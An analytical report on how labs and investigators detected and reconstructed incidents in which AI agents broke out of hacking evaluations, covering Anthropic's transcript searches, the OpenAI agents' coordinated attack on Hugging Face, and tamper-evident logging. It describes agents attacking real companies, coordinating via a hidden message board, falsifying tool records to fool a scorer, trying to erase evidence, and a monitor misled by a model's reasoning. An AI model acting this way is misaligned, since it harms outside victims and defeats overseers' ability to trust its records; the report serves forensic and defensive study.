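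Anthropic's phrase about severity leaves room for milder cases, but Anthropic neither counts them nor says what threshold it used. A model that reached the internet, tried a few passwords on a stranger's server and gave up might fall below that threshold. Such a run would have done little harm, but it would reveal the same opening as a serious breach, so it would help an investigator find out how long the boundary had been broken.

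The phrase also covers only what the filter could detect, and a filter for public addresses will not reliably catch a breach that stays inside the lab. A transcript of an agent using OpenAI's internal message board, for example, might not contain any public addresses. Anthropic reports that each of its four incidents involved a single model acting alone, with no sign of coordination. That is good evidence about those incidents, but the search that found them was not designed to detect agents cooperating over an internal service.

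Anthropic searched well beyond hacking tests, and the only serious intrusions it found came from a single outside firm's environments. If Claude had regularly broken into other organizations during ordinary training, a search this large would very probably have found at least one more case. The search is much stronger evidence that long, conspicuous attacks over the internet were rare than that there were exactly four.

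Anthropic describes both of its searches as going through transcripts. Network logs could have provided a separate check, because any connection to an outside system is a reason to investigate when a test is supposed to have no internet access, whatever the transcript contains. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

### When the reader is also a model

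Unlike a simple filter, the second stage can be persuaded by the contents of a transcript. Anthropic found this when it used the incidents to test another system, an offline monitor that reads transcripts after the fact. The monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 with instructions to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, followed by a second filter.

A search of old transcripts would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case if the monitor had read Claude's reasoning. That reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50%.

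Reviewers sometimes need to see the reasoning. The monitor flagged the research model's attack, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. The commands and outputs alone did not make clear that the target belonged to an uninvolved company. Reading each flagged transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would double the work but might have caught both breaches.

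The wider search found the Mythos 5 incident, so its reader was evidently not fooled in the same way. But Anthropic already knew about that incident. A harder test would be a similar breach in which the model gave a different but equally convincing excuse.

### How AISI, Irregular and Meta found their cases

After AISI's security monitoring flagged the Tor traffic on July 28, staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Over the following hours and days, they reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, using automated scanning and manual analysis by experts. The runs were few enough for people to check closely, and AISI could give an exact count of the unsanctioned actions. The earliest dated from July 25, so the behavior had gone on for up to three days before the alert.

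Anthropic's first-stage filter would not have helped at AISI, because the agents had internet access on purpose and public addresses would turn up in runs where nothing had gone wrong. Reviewers had to look at what an agent did online, such as creating accounts or writing to strangers. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed. That will be harder than the July review, since no single alert identifies the relevant runs.

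After working with one of its clients on the problem, Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed all the relevant logs, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It found that models from several clients had attacked the same real website, which had the same name as a fictional company in the test.

No lab could have learned this from its own archive. Claude Opus 4.7 did come across a clue when it found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" inside the real company's system. Anthropic suspects other AI models had left them behind. A lab can search its own transcripts for such traces, but only the evaluator or the victim can see the visits of every lab's models together.

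Irregular reports that breaches occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Anthropic's July figures show six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a breach, and a smaller chance if they read only the beginnings. Irregular also explains that ordinary security tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test, which fits the results from Anthropic's classifiers.

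In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec objects that monitoring these tests is essentially Irregular's job. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out that Irregular's post contains no dates and nothing an outsider could check. Irregular gives neither the total number of incidents nor the number of simulations it ran, so readers can't work out the total from the rate.

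The criticism seems fair, and Irregular's description also creates a practical problem. Irregular writes that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that the disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. But Anthropic's July report describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents, and the fourth came from yet another challenge. Investigators who took Irregular's description literally would search the runs of one scenario and miss most of Anthropic's cases.

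On August 4, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside testing partners had also found cases in which its models went beyond the limits of their tests. Willison (2026) identifies the partners as AISI and Irregular, and quotes OpenAI's description of the Irregular case, in which a model attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target.

Meta has disclosed the least. Its spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had exploited a vulnerability at another company. A source told Mann, who wrote *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model also changed that company's internal systems. Meta had not confirmed this or released a full incident report when ComplexDiscovery compared the cases in August.

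The published accounts leave open who noticed Meta's breach and how many other runs anyone checked. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised the first point indirectly in a letter questioning whether Meta's systems for detecting anomalies in real time were adequate. The number of runs checked matters at least as much, because one reported incident means something quite different if the lab searched all its runs than if it reported the incident because its evaluator mentioned it.

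### When the lab did not keep the flags

A review depends on what the lab stored, and a setting meant for one purpose can stop the storing without anyone noticing. Anthropic found such a gap in its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers to produce training data. The concern there was people misusing the model rather than a model escaping, but the records had the same problem.

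The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarizes Anthropic's August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not block anything on the contractor platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no record of suspicious exchanges reached a reviewer. Reviewers could not have told from an empty queue whether anyone was misusing the platforms.

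Anthropic could repair some of the damage because it still had the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

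The sampling is the weak point. It makes sense to read every transcript that has no innocent explanation, but red-teaming is also the best cover for someone with bad intentions. The risk report acknowledges that before April 2026 one of the contractors' firms could probably have hired a malicious person, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Finding no misuse in a sample of 30 transcripts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with misuse in as many as 34 of the full 378. Reading the other 348 would have been little work compared with scanning 133 million exchanges.

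Anthropic could scan the transcripts again only because it had kept them. Similarly, a lab can't search a container's process list if nobody saved it. Labs therefore have to decide what to keep before they know what they will need to look for, and then check that the system is keeping it. One simple check is to send a harmless test message that should trigger a flag and see whether it reaches the review queue.

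Anthropic concluded that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, published in February while the gap was still open. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

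## Reconstructing what the agents did

Once a lab knows that agents got out, investigators have to turn scattered records into a timeline. They collect any that might be relevant and decode the parts that the agents compressed or disguised. Then they align the timestamps to one clock, link each action to the run that produced it, group related actions so a person can follow them, and look for gaps.

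Two teams reconstructed the July attack from different records. Hugging Face used the commands the agents had run against it. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices with the agents' messages and reasoning.

### The attack from the victim's side

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) came out on July 27, two weeks after the attack ended. The accompanying replay shows 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters, sorted into nine phases. The average cluster holds fewer than three actions, so clustering alone still left a list too long to read comfortably in full.

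Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face's machines. The agents launched the attack from a sandbox they had taken over, which a third party was running on the cloud service Modal. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on that sandbox. Hugging Face combined those logs with its own, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored report from a security firm.

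According to daily counts from noze, 4,914 of the 17,613 actions (28%) took place on July 9 and 10, before the agents had extracted any files from a Hugging Face server. The company's own logs could have held only fragments of those two days, such as requests for access to restricted datasets. Without the launch point's logs, a victim would have started its timeline about two days late.

The agents' actions were a poor guide to their motives. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out how to generate the hidden data they were supposed to capture, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far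 as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check. The agents hoped records of other runs would show them how to fool the scorer. The security firm had only the files the agents left behind, and nothing in those files distinguished the agents from an intruder with much broader aims.

### Models that refuse to read the evidence

Hugging Face gave most of the reading to AI agents. They went through the action log, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

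Hugging Face couldn't use the first models it tried. Analyzing an attack means sending large amounts of real attack code to the model, and the companies that host the leading commercial models block such requests because their filters can't distinguish investigators from intruders. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

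The replacement, GLM-5.2, was a few months behind the best models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. This is worrying in general, but it is probably part of why the model didn't refuse to read the logs.

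Wijk and colleagues ran into the same kind of filter inside OpenAI, until OpenAI gave them GPT-5.6 Sol with the filter off. Few victims could arrange that during an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. A company can check this with little effort by trying its chosen model on the records of an old intrusion.

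### What outsiders found later

Two months after the attack, another set of records turned up in public. When the agents first got online, they could load web pages but not send data, so they used a public link shortener to store code in pieces. Each link held one piece and the address of the next. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how a group of outside researchers found a chain of a dozen such links, then searched for the rest of the almost one million the agents had made. In two weeks, the researchers reassembled more than 80,000 payloads, in hundreds of encodings. Some payloads were encrypted with keys that appeared only in other chains, so they could not be decrypted by examining one chain at a time.

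This was an unplanned test of Hugging Face's reconstruction, and the result was mixed. The company told the researchers that it already had the payloads, which suggests that it had missed little of what the agents ran. But it answered within four days, so it may have compared only a sample. It also had not known about these links, some of which contained its own access keys. It had revoked the keys in July, but the links had stayed public for more than two months.

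### Decoding the message board

OpenAI copied the main message board on July 20. The board was a part of the package server's cache that held about 20 million entries. Agents consistently started their messages with "zz", probably because their tool for reading the cache listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top. Wijk and colleagues could therefore pick out 1,200,597 entries with a simple search. With an OpenAI researcher, they also examined the other 18.8 million and found plenty of cheating but nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

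Because the messages were mostly folder names, which have limited length, an agent usually sent a file by compressing it, cutting it into pieces and posting each piece as a separate entry. These pieces made up 87% of the 1.2 million entries, and a plain text search would have found almost nothing in them. The team's software grouped the pieces by name, put them in order, joined them and tested whether the result was a valid file of a known type.

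This worked for 4,489 files. Another 1,366 were recognizably files but were incomplete or damaged. These averaged 314 pieces, compared with 138 for the intact files, perhaps because a file in more pieces has more chances to lose one. The investigators could not properly open the damaged files, which account for 36% of all the entries on the board.

The team reduced the 1.2 million entries to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. It believes the entries it couldn't classify contain a few hundred more files and a few thousand more messages, so it puts the total at more than 70,000.

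Decoded messages could still be hard to understand. For example, the first message on the main board asked for ideas about a bug with "no consumer", which makes sense only if you know that the program the sender had to attack threw away the output the sender needed. The team therefore traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. For each stretch of transcript, a model picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, and explained them from the context. Matching the two lists showed which agents had influenced which others.

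One agent with a large remaining budget was directing much of the work. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received assignments from it, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 49%, but even 15% is a lot for one agent among 1,200.

This matching produced about 110,000 messages, more than the board seems to have contained. The model counted some messages twice and included others that agents had tried and failed to post. The enlarged dataset is useful for finding out what the agents were working on, which is how the team used it, but not for counting messages.

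### Rebuilding the clock

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not feasibly recover those times within its limits on time and computing power. Some runs lasted for days, so the start and end times were not enough to tell which agent did something first.

Agents often saw the time while working, such as when they ran a command that printed the date or loaded a web page with a fresh timestamp. Wijk and colleagues found these moments and spaced the steps between them evenly in time. If an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again at 14:30, with 60 steps in between, the 20th step would be assigned 14:10. But if the first of those steps was a command that took 20 minutes, the 20th step really happened at about 14:23.

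To test the method, the team hid a known time, estimated it from the neighboring ones and compared the two. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The team notes that the test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to come in clusters and a time with close neighbors is easy to estimate.

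The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of these, the agent had seen the time, and the investigators' figures were right to within seconds. The investigators had estimated the other ten times, and were right to within a few minutes. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. If a quarter of all the estimates were much worse, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time.

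The team's timing seems accurate enough for the main events. The team puts the first extraction of files from Hugging Face at around 04:40 on July 11 and the first commands on its servers at around 16:00, and OpenAI's chronology has 04:38 and 16:07. The security firm behind the SC Media report provides another check, which doesn't depend on OpenAI. It found two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen files, and recovered 510 of the 544 objects in them, along with upload times from its own monitoring system. The uploads began at 17:01 on July 11, about an hour after the agents first ran commands, and ended at 01:38 that night. Wijk and colleagues, working from transcripts, found that a large share of the agents suddenly stopped at around 01:30. They suspect that an outside process killed the runs, but they don't know.

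The order of events is less certain when they happened close together. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool record before the agent whose method the others adopted, but the investigators acknowledge that their times may be wrong. One apparent case is dated before the message board existed, which they attribute to a misordered transcript, a bad timestamp or a false detection. They would not have had to guess if the stored transcripts had included a time for each action.

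### Were any transcripts missing?

OpenAI selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities used. By their second visit, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and looked for the transcript in which each was written. This works because the board is a separate record, so messages from a missing transcript still appear there.

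Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of them to their source. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages. About 300 were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced 25% of those, so the investigators had been studying less than half of the attack.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search. It took every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that contained the message board's name followed by "zz". This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, and brought the total to about 1,300. An agent that used the board could hardly avoid leaving that string in its transcript, so no one had to guess what an attack would look like, as they had for the first search.

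The team drew 100 new messages and repeated the test. An AI analyst found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases. In six more it found the agent but not the action, and in one it found nothing. (The detailed breakdown adds up to 101, perhaps because a message sent by a background script fits two of its rows. A difference of one message moves the results by only a percentage point or so.)

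| Test | Messages traced | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 transcripts, attack messages, first search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| Same messages, OpenAI's search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| Same transcripts, OpenAI's larger sample | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 transcripts, agent found | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6% to 99.97% |
| About 1,300 transcripts, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |

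The team concludes that its transcripts cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a reasonable best guess, although the sample would also fit a figure slightly below 95%. The team estimates that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The rest is missing mostly because some transcripts end early and because a container reset erases the latest part of an agent's transcript. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that had lost part of its transcript in a reset, and it remarked in its reasoning that it saw messages from itself that it did not remember sending.

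This test gives more weight to agents that wrote more. If the dataset lacked 100 agents that had each posted a single message, their posts would make up about 0.15% of the messages, and a sample of 100 messages would have only about a one in seven chance of including any of them. An agent that never posted on the main board could not appear in the sample. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized communication through the package server, but agents also passed files through outside services and datasets on Hugging Face.

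A test that starts from the victim's records would cover some of these cases. Investigators could draw 100 of Hugging Face's 17,613 recorded actions at random and look for the run that produced each one. The more recorded actions an attacker took, the more likely it would be to turn up, even if it never touched the board.

### How many agents took part

Using the larger dataset, Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that communicated on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers were instances of the internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

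The first number is more reliable because using the board leaves a distinctive string in the transcript. The second depends on a definition and on a model's judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts and flagged agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems or did something clearly meant to help the attack, such as looking for exposed credentials. A narrower definition would give a smaller number, and without an error rate for the model's labels, it is hard to say how far off 700 might be.

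Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion that agents on the board normally joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. By the afternoon of July 11, most of the traffic on the board was about Hugging Face. An investigator who had read only the most dramatic transcripts might have wrongly blamed a few unusual runs.

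### AI models as forensic analysts

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues free model time, and they used about $400,000 worth in six days, or about $300 per transcript. Most of it went to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed trees of other agents, and they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The team says a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, though it agrees that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors its AI analysts made. The length of the transcripts supports the team's claim, since many ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, or about 50 hours of reading. Even at only a million tokens each, reading 1,300 transcripts would take 65,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

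The analysis contained significant errors. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed that agents were falsifying tool records, and the investigators learned of this only on their third visit.

A charitable summary is harder to catch than a missing block of data. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and described the change as a temporary network diagnostic. The AI analyst that summarized the episode did not make clear that this description was a deception. When the team asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it said the first might have overstated the problem because the agent had approval from the message board, which consisted of the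 other attackers. Anthropic's offline monitor made a similar mistake when it accepted Claude's belief that the real internet was a simulation.

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack it was analyzing. Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that it deliberately misled them, and they worry that reading so many transcripts of agents helping one another could have made it more inclined to do the same. They noticed no lies but are not confident they would have caught one.

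How much this matters depends on the finding. If the model had misreported who wrote a message, the investigators could have checked the transcript. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans is harder to check. It fits the impression of OpenAI's own researchers, but otherwise it rests largely on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of millions of tokens. The model reported only weak examples of hiding, as it would have if it were covering for other agents.

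The easiest safeguard would be to repeat the most important sweeps with a model that had no part in the attack. Hugging Face had already shown that GLM-5.2 could analyze this incident, and because it is an open-weight model, OpenAI could have run it on its own machines without sending any transcripts outside the company. Two models can share a blind spot, but a model from another company is less likely to share one about GPT-5.6 Sol.

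People could also measure the model's error rates directly. They could label a few hundred random stretches of transcript without seeing the model's labels, then compare the two sets to find how often the model missed an attacker or wrongly flagged an innocent agent. For rare behavior, such as deceiving humans, planted cases would work better.

Both checks need human time, which by the end was scarcer than tokens. Over the three visits, OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts but did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of them, including the one on evading security checks.

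## Whether the records can be trusted

Much of what investigators know about the July attack comes from transcripts, and many of the agents in those transcripts wanted to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found clear interest in tampering among at least 20% of the agents they studied, and their looser early estimates were around 50%. Investigators therefore have to test a transcript before they rely on it, and the right test depends on how it might be wrong.

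| Failure | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Never written | The harness drops a model's reply without noting it | Compare with a log that another system keeps |
| Lost | A container reset erases the latest part of a run | Number the entries and copy each one elsewhere at once |
| Edited afterwards | An agent deletes the line that shows it cheating | Use a hash chain, and store its latest hash out of reach |
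| False when written | The transcript shows an output that the command did not produce | Compare with a log of what the machine really ran |

Records can have gaps even when nobody has tampered with them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of several harnesses with a log kept outside the harness. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, with no sign that anything was missing. Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

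Engineers can prevent some gaps in the log by letting an agent's action take effect only after it has been recorded. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that works this way. If the logger crashes, the agent has to wait instead of acting without a record. The system does not detect a logger that an intruder controls.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that container resets in July also erased about 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the message board. These losses could bias the record, because some agents tried to trigger resets on purpose, and at least one considered doing so to wipe evidence of cheating from its transcript. The team saw no attempt succeed. It acknowledges that a successful attempt could have erased its own traces, though the agents' long history of failures makes this unlikely.

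### The falsified tool records

In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, agents had made the record show a false command or output. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small test and easy to spot. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause. The transcript shows a different word with no pause, and the agent then celebrates in its reasoning that the trick worked.

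The sweep found 96 cases, but the true number is probably somewhat higher. It missed several others that the team knew about, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts, had trouble following what happened in background processes, and many transcripts lacked part of the run.

The agents wanted their transcripts to show that they had found the answer by the intended route. But many had already seen the answer in a way they thought would disqualify them, and falsifying new entries could not remove the old ones, so some tried to edit earlier entries too. They commonly changed log files inside their own containers, but a different mechanism produced the transcripts that OpenAI kept, so the edits did not affect those transcripts. Some agents realized this, and one described the log it could edit as "Not source of truth." The team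 found no successful edit of an earlier transcript entry up to July 13, the end of the period it studied.

OpenAI's separate logging seems to have protected entries once they were in the transcript, but it could not protect against output that was already false when it reached the logger.

### Can both accounts be right?

OpenAI's technical report describes the same events more reassuringly, stating that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Yet Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had given them.

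The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log entry after the system had stored it. A falsified output does not alter the log, which correctly preserves what the tool system returned. The accounts would also be consistent if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report describes such a record. Wijk and colleagues guess that a model checking for cheating would have read transcripts like theirs. OpenAI was not running the transcript check that the agents feared, so falsified records could not have misled the graders on that point.

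OpenAI's statement is wrong for at least 96 runs if it means that the monitors would have seen the real commands and outputs, and if the monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators. The narrower meaning seems more likely, but most readers would take the statement as a broader assurance. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what a monitor receives for a step known to be falsified. Wijk and colleagues could not address the wording because they did not see OpenAI's report before it and their own came out on August 26.

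### Would larger tampering have left traces?

A perfect falsification would be invisible in the transcript, so finding only crude ones does not rule out others. Wijk and colleagues argue against the worst case, in which agents tampered and erased all evidence of it. Such tampering would go far beyond the tests the team saw. If agents had attempted it, the team would expect to have found some intermediate cases, but it found none.

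The way the agents worked gives some reason to trust the records. They developed the techniques together over several days and announced their progress on the message board. Preparing a falsification took steps that were visible in the transcript, so an investigator could search for them even if the result looked genuine. The agents also had little time to prepare one, because the most capable techniques appeared on the morning of July 11 and many of the agents stopped running that night, probably before they could submit their answers.

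But the argument works only if the team would have noticed the cases in between. Suppose five transcripts contained moderately ambitious falsifications, and the sweep had an independent 50% chance of catching each. It would miss all five about 3% of the time. With a 10% chance of catching each, that rises to about 59%. The team did not measure this chance. The sweep missed some of the crude cases and did not thoroughly search the message board for announcements of more ambitious tampering.

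Staff could fairly easily measure the chance that the sweep misses a falsified transcript. They could take clean transcripts, falsify them with increasing subtlety and see when the sweep stops finding the changes. Until someone does this, the absence of intermediate cases is moderate evidence that the July transcripts are mostly sound.

The absence of practice attempts would be weaker evidence if the model was hiding from people. The July agents practiced openly because they were trying to fool an automated scorer. An agent that expected a human investigation would have a reason to avoid leaving practice attempts behind, and it might not need to practice if another agent gave it a finished tool.

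### What a hash chain can show

Engineers have a standard way to reveal edits to a log. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and with a good function it is impractical to find a second text with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

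*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *m*ᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data. The chain begins from a fixed value, *h*₀. Suppose that a log has three entries and that an agent wants to hide a download by changing the second one to a folder listing. (The hashes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.)

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the edit | Recalculated hash |
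|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 install package | 7c1e | 14:02 install package | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:20 download 40 MB | b05a | 14:20 list folder | e812 |
| 3 | 14:41 run program | 39d4 | 14:41 run program | 50f7 |

If the agent changes only the text, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets e812, while the log still has b05a. The agent can replace b05a with e812, but the third hash depends on the second, so the mismatch moves to entry 3. An agent that can write to the whole log can replace that hash too. The chain is then consistent, and a check of the log alone will find nothing wrong.

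The remaining evidence is the original final hash, 39d4, if someone stored a copy where the agent could not change it. A copy beside the log would not help, because the agent could replace both. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, recommends keeping the copy in outside storage, such as a storage bucket locked against changes. The outside copy also makes it possible to detect that an agent has deleted the last few entries, since the shortened chain would still be valid but its final hash would not match.

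An intruder can still rewrite anything added since the last deposit, so labs should make deposits often. Frequent deposits can be inexpensive. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) deposited a hash on a public blockchain after every 100 events, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. Recording added about 48 microseconds to each event. In tests on synthetic workloads, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, with no false alarms. The blockchain is useful mainly when two organizations have not agreed on who should hold the hashes. For an internal audit, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough.

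Long before AI agents, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) described how to protect a log on a machine that an intruder may take over. The method adds a changing secret key to the chain. The machine uses the key to compute an authentication code for each entry, then puts the key through a one-way function to get the next key and erases the old one. An intruder that takes over at 15:00 finds only the current key and cannot compute the earlier ones, so it cannot forge replacements for earlier entries. It can delete them, but a trusted machine that knows the starting key will detect the deletion when the two machines next communicate. The method does not stop the intruder from writing false entries after 15:00.

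Schneier and Kelsey also point out that none of this is necessary if the machine has a fast, reliable and constant connection to a trusted machine, because it can send each entry there immediately. AI labs can usually arrange such a connection inside their own data centers. The hash chain then protects against someone who gets into the log server.

A chain helps only if someone checks it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a system in which outside auditors collect the log's past hashes and demand proof that the current log still matches them. With a plain chain, an auditor might need 800 MB of data to confirm that one entry belongs to a log of 80 million. Crosby and Wallach cut this to 3 KB by arranging the hashes in a tree, combining them in pairs until one remained. A proof then needs only a few hashes from each of about 27 levels.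 An outside investigator could use such a proof to confirm that a transcript entry came from a lab's log without receiving the whole log.

A hash cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28. A hash chain over OpenAI's transcripts would likewise have preserved every falsified tool record. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey warns that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

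The July agents had a similar problem. Anyone could post on their message board under any name, and on July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, at least 19 had posted public keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed which key holder had written a message but not whether the message was true. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

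### Keeping the agent away from the log

Cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. For prevention, Schneier and Kelsey recommend hardware that can only add data, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Labs today can use append-only storage, which lets new entries be added but not changed or deleted.

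Append-only storage protects a log only if its permissions are set correctly. An agent's container should be able to submit entries but not edit them, and the accounts that manage the log should be separate from those that run the agents' tools. OpenAI's message board, which wasn't designed as a log, lacked this separation. It was stored on the same package server that the agents attacked, and they regained administrator control of that server on July 13, a week before OpenAI copied the board.

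Wijk and colleagues found attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. They think it unlikely that the agents materially altered the board, partly because the agents had little reason to, but they cannot rule it out. Their test traced messages on the board back to transcripts, so it could not detect deleted messages. Investigators could check for deletions by taking messages that the transcripts show agents posting successfully and looking for them on the board.

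Dai and colleagues examined 16 common agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept an append-only log, but the agent software wrote it. The other 13 had no such log.

Even when a lab separates permissions internally, outsiders still have to trust the lab. An append-only log that the operator controls can reveal tampering, but as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, users still have to trust the operator. Wijk and colleagues noticed no redactions in their transcripts but had to rely on OpenAI's word that there were none. If OpenAI had given an outside party a hash of each transcript when the run ended, the investigators could have checked that the files were unchanged.

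### Comparing the transcript with an independent record

To catch an entry that was false when written, investigators need a record that the agent neither wrote nor could reach. To test how well this works, Dai and colleagues logged the processes that ran and the messages to and from the model, all from outside the harness. They then removed, changed or added one item in each of a set of harness records and compared the altered records with the log. An item that appeared only in the log pointed to an omission, and an item that appeared only in the record pointed to a fabrication.

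The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In another set, which covered five record formats, it caught 109 of 115. Readers who had only the record did much worse. One of the better models flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of clean ones. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. Investigations like the one in July, where a model did most of the reading, could have the same problem.

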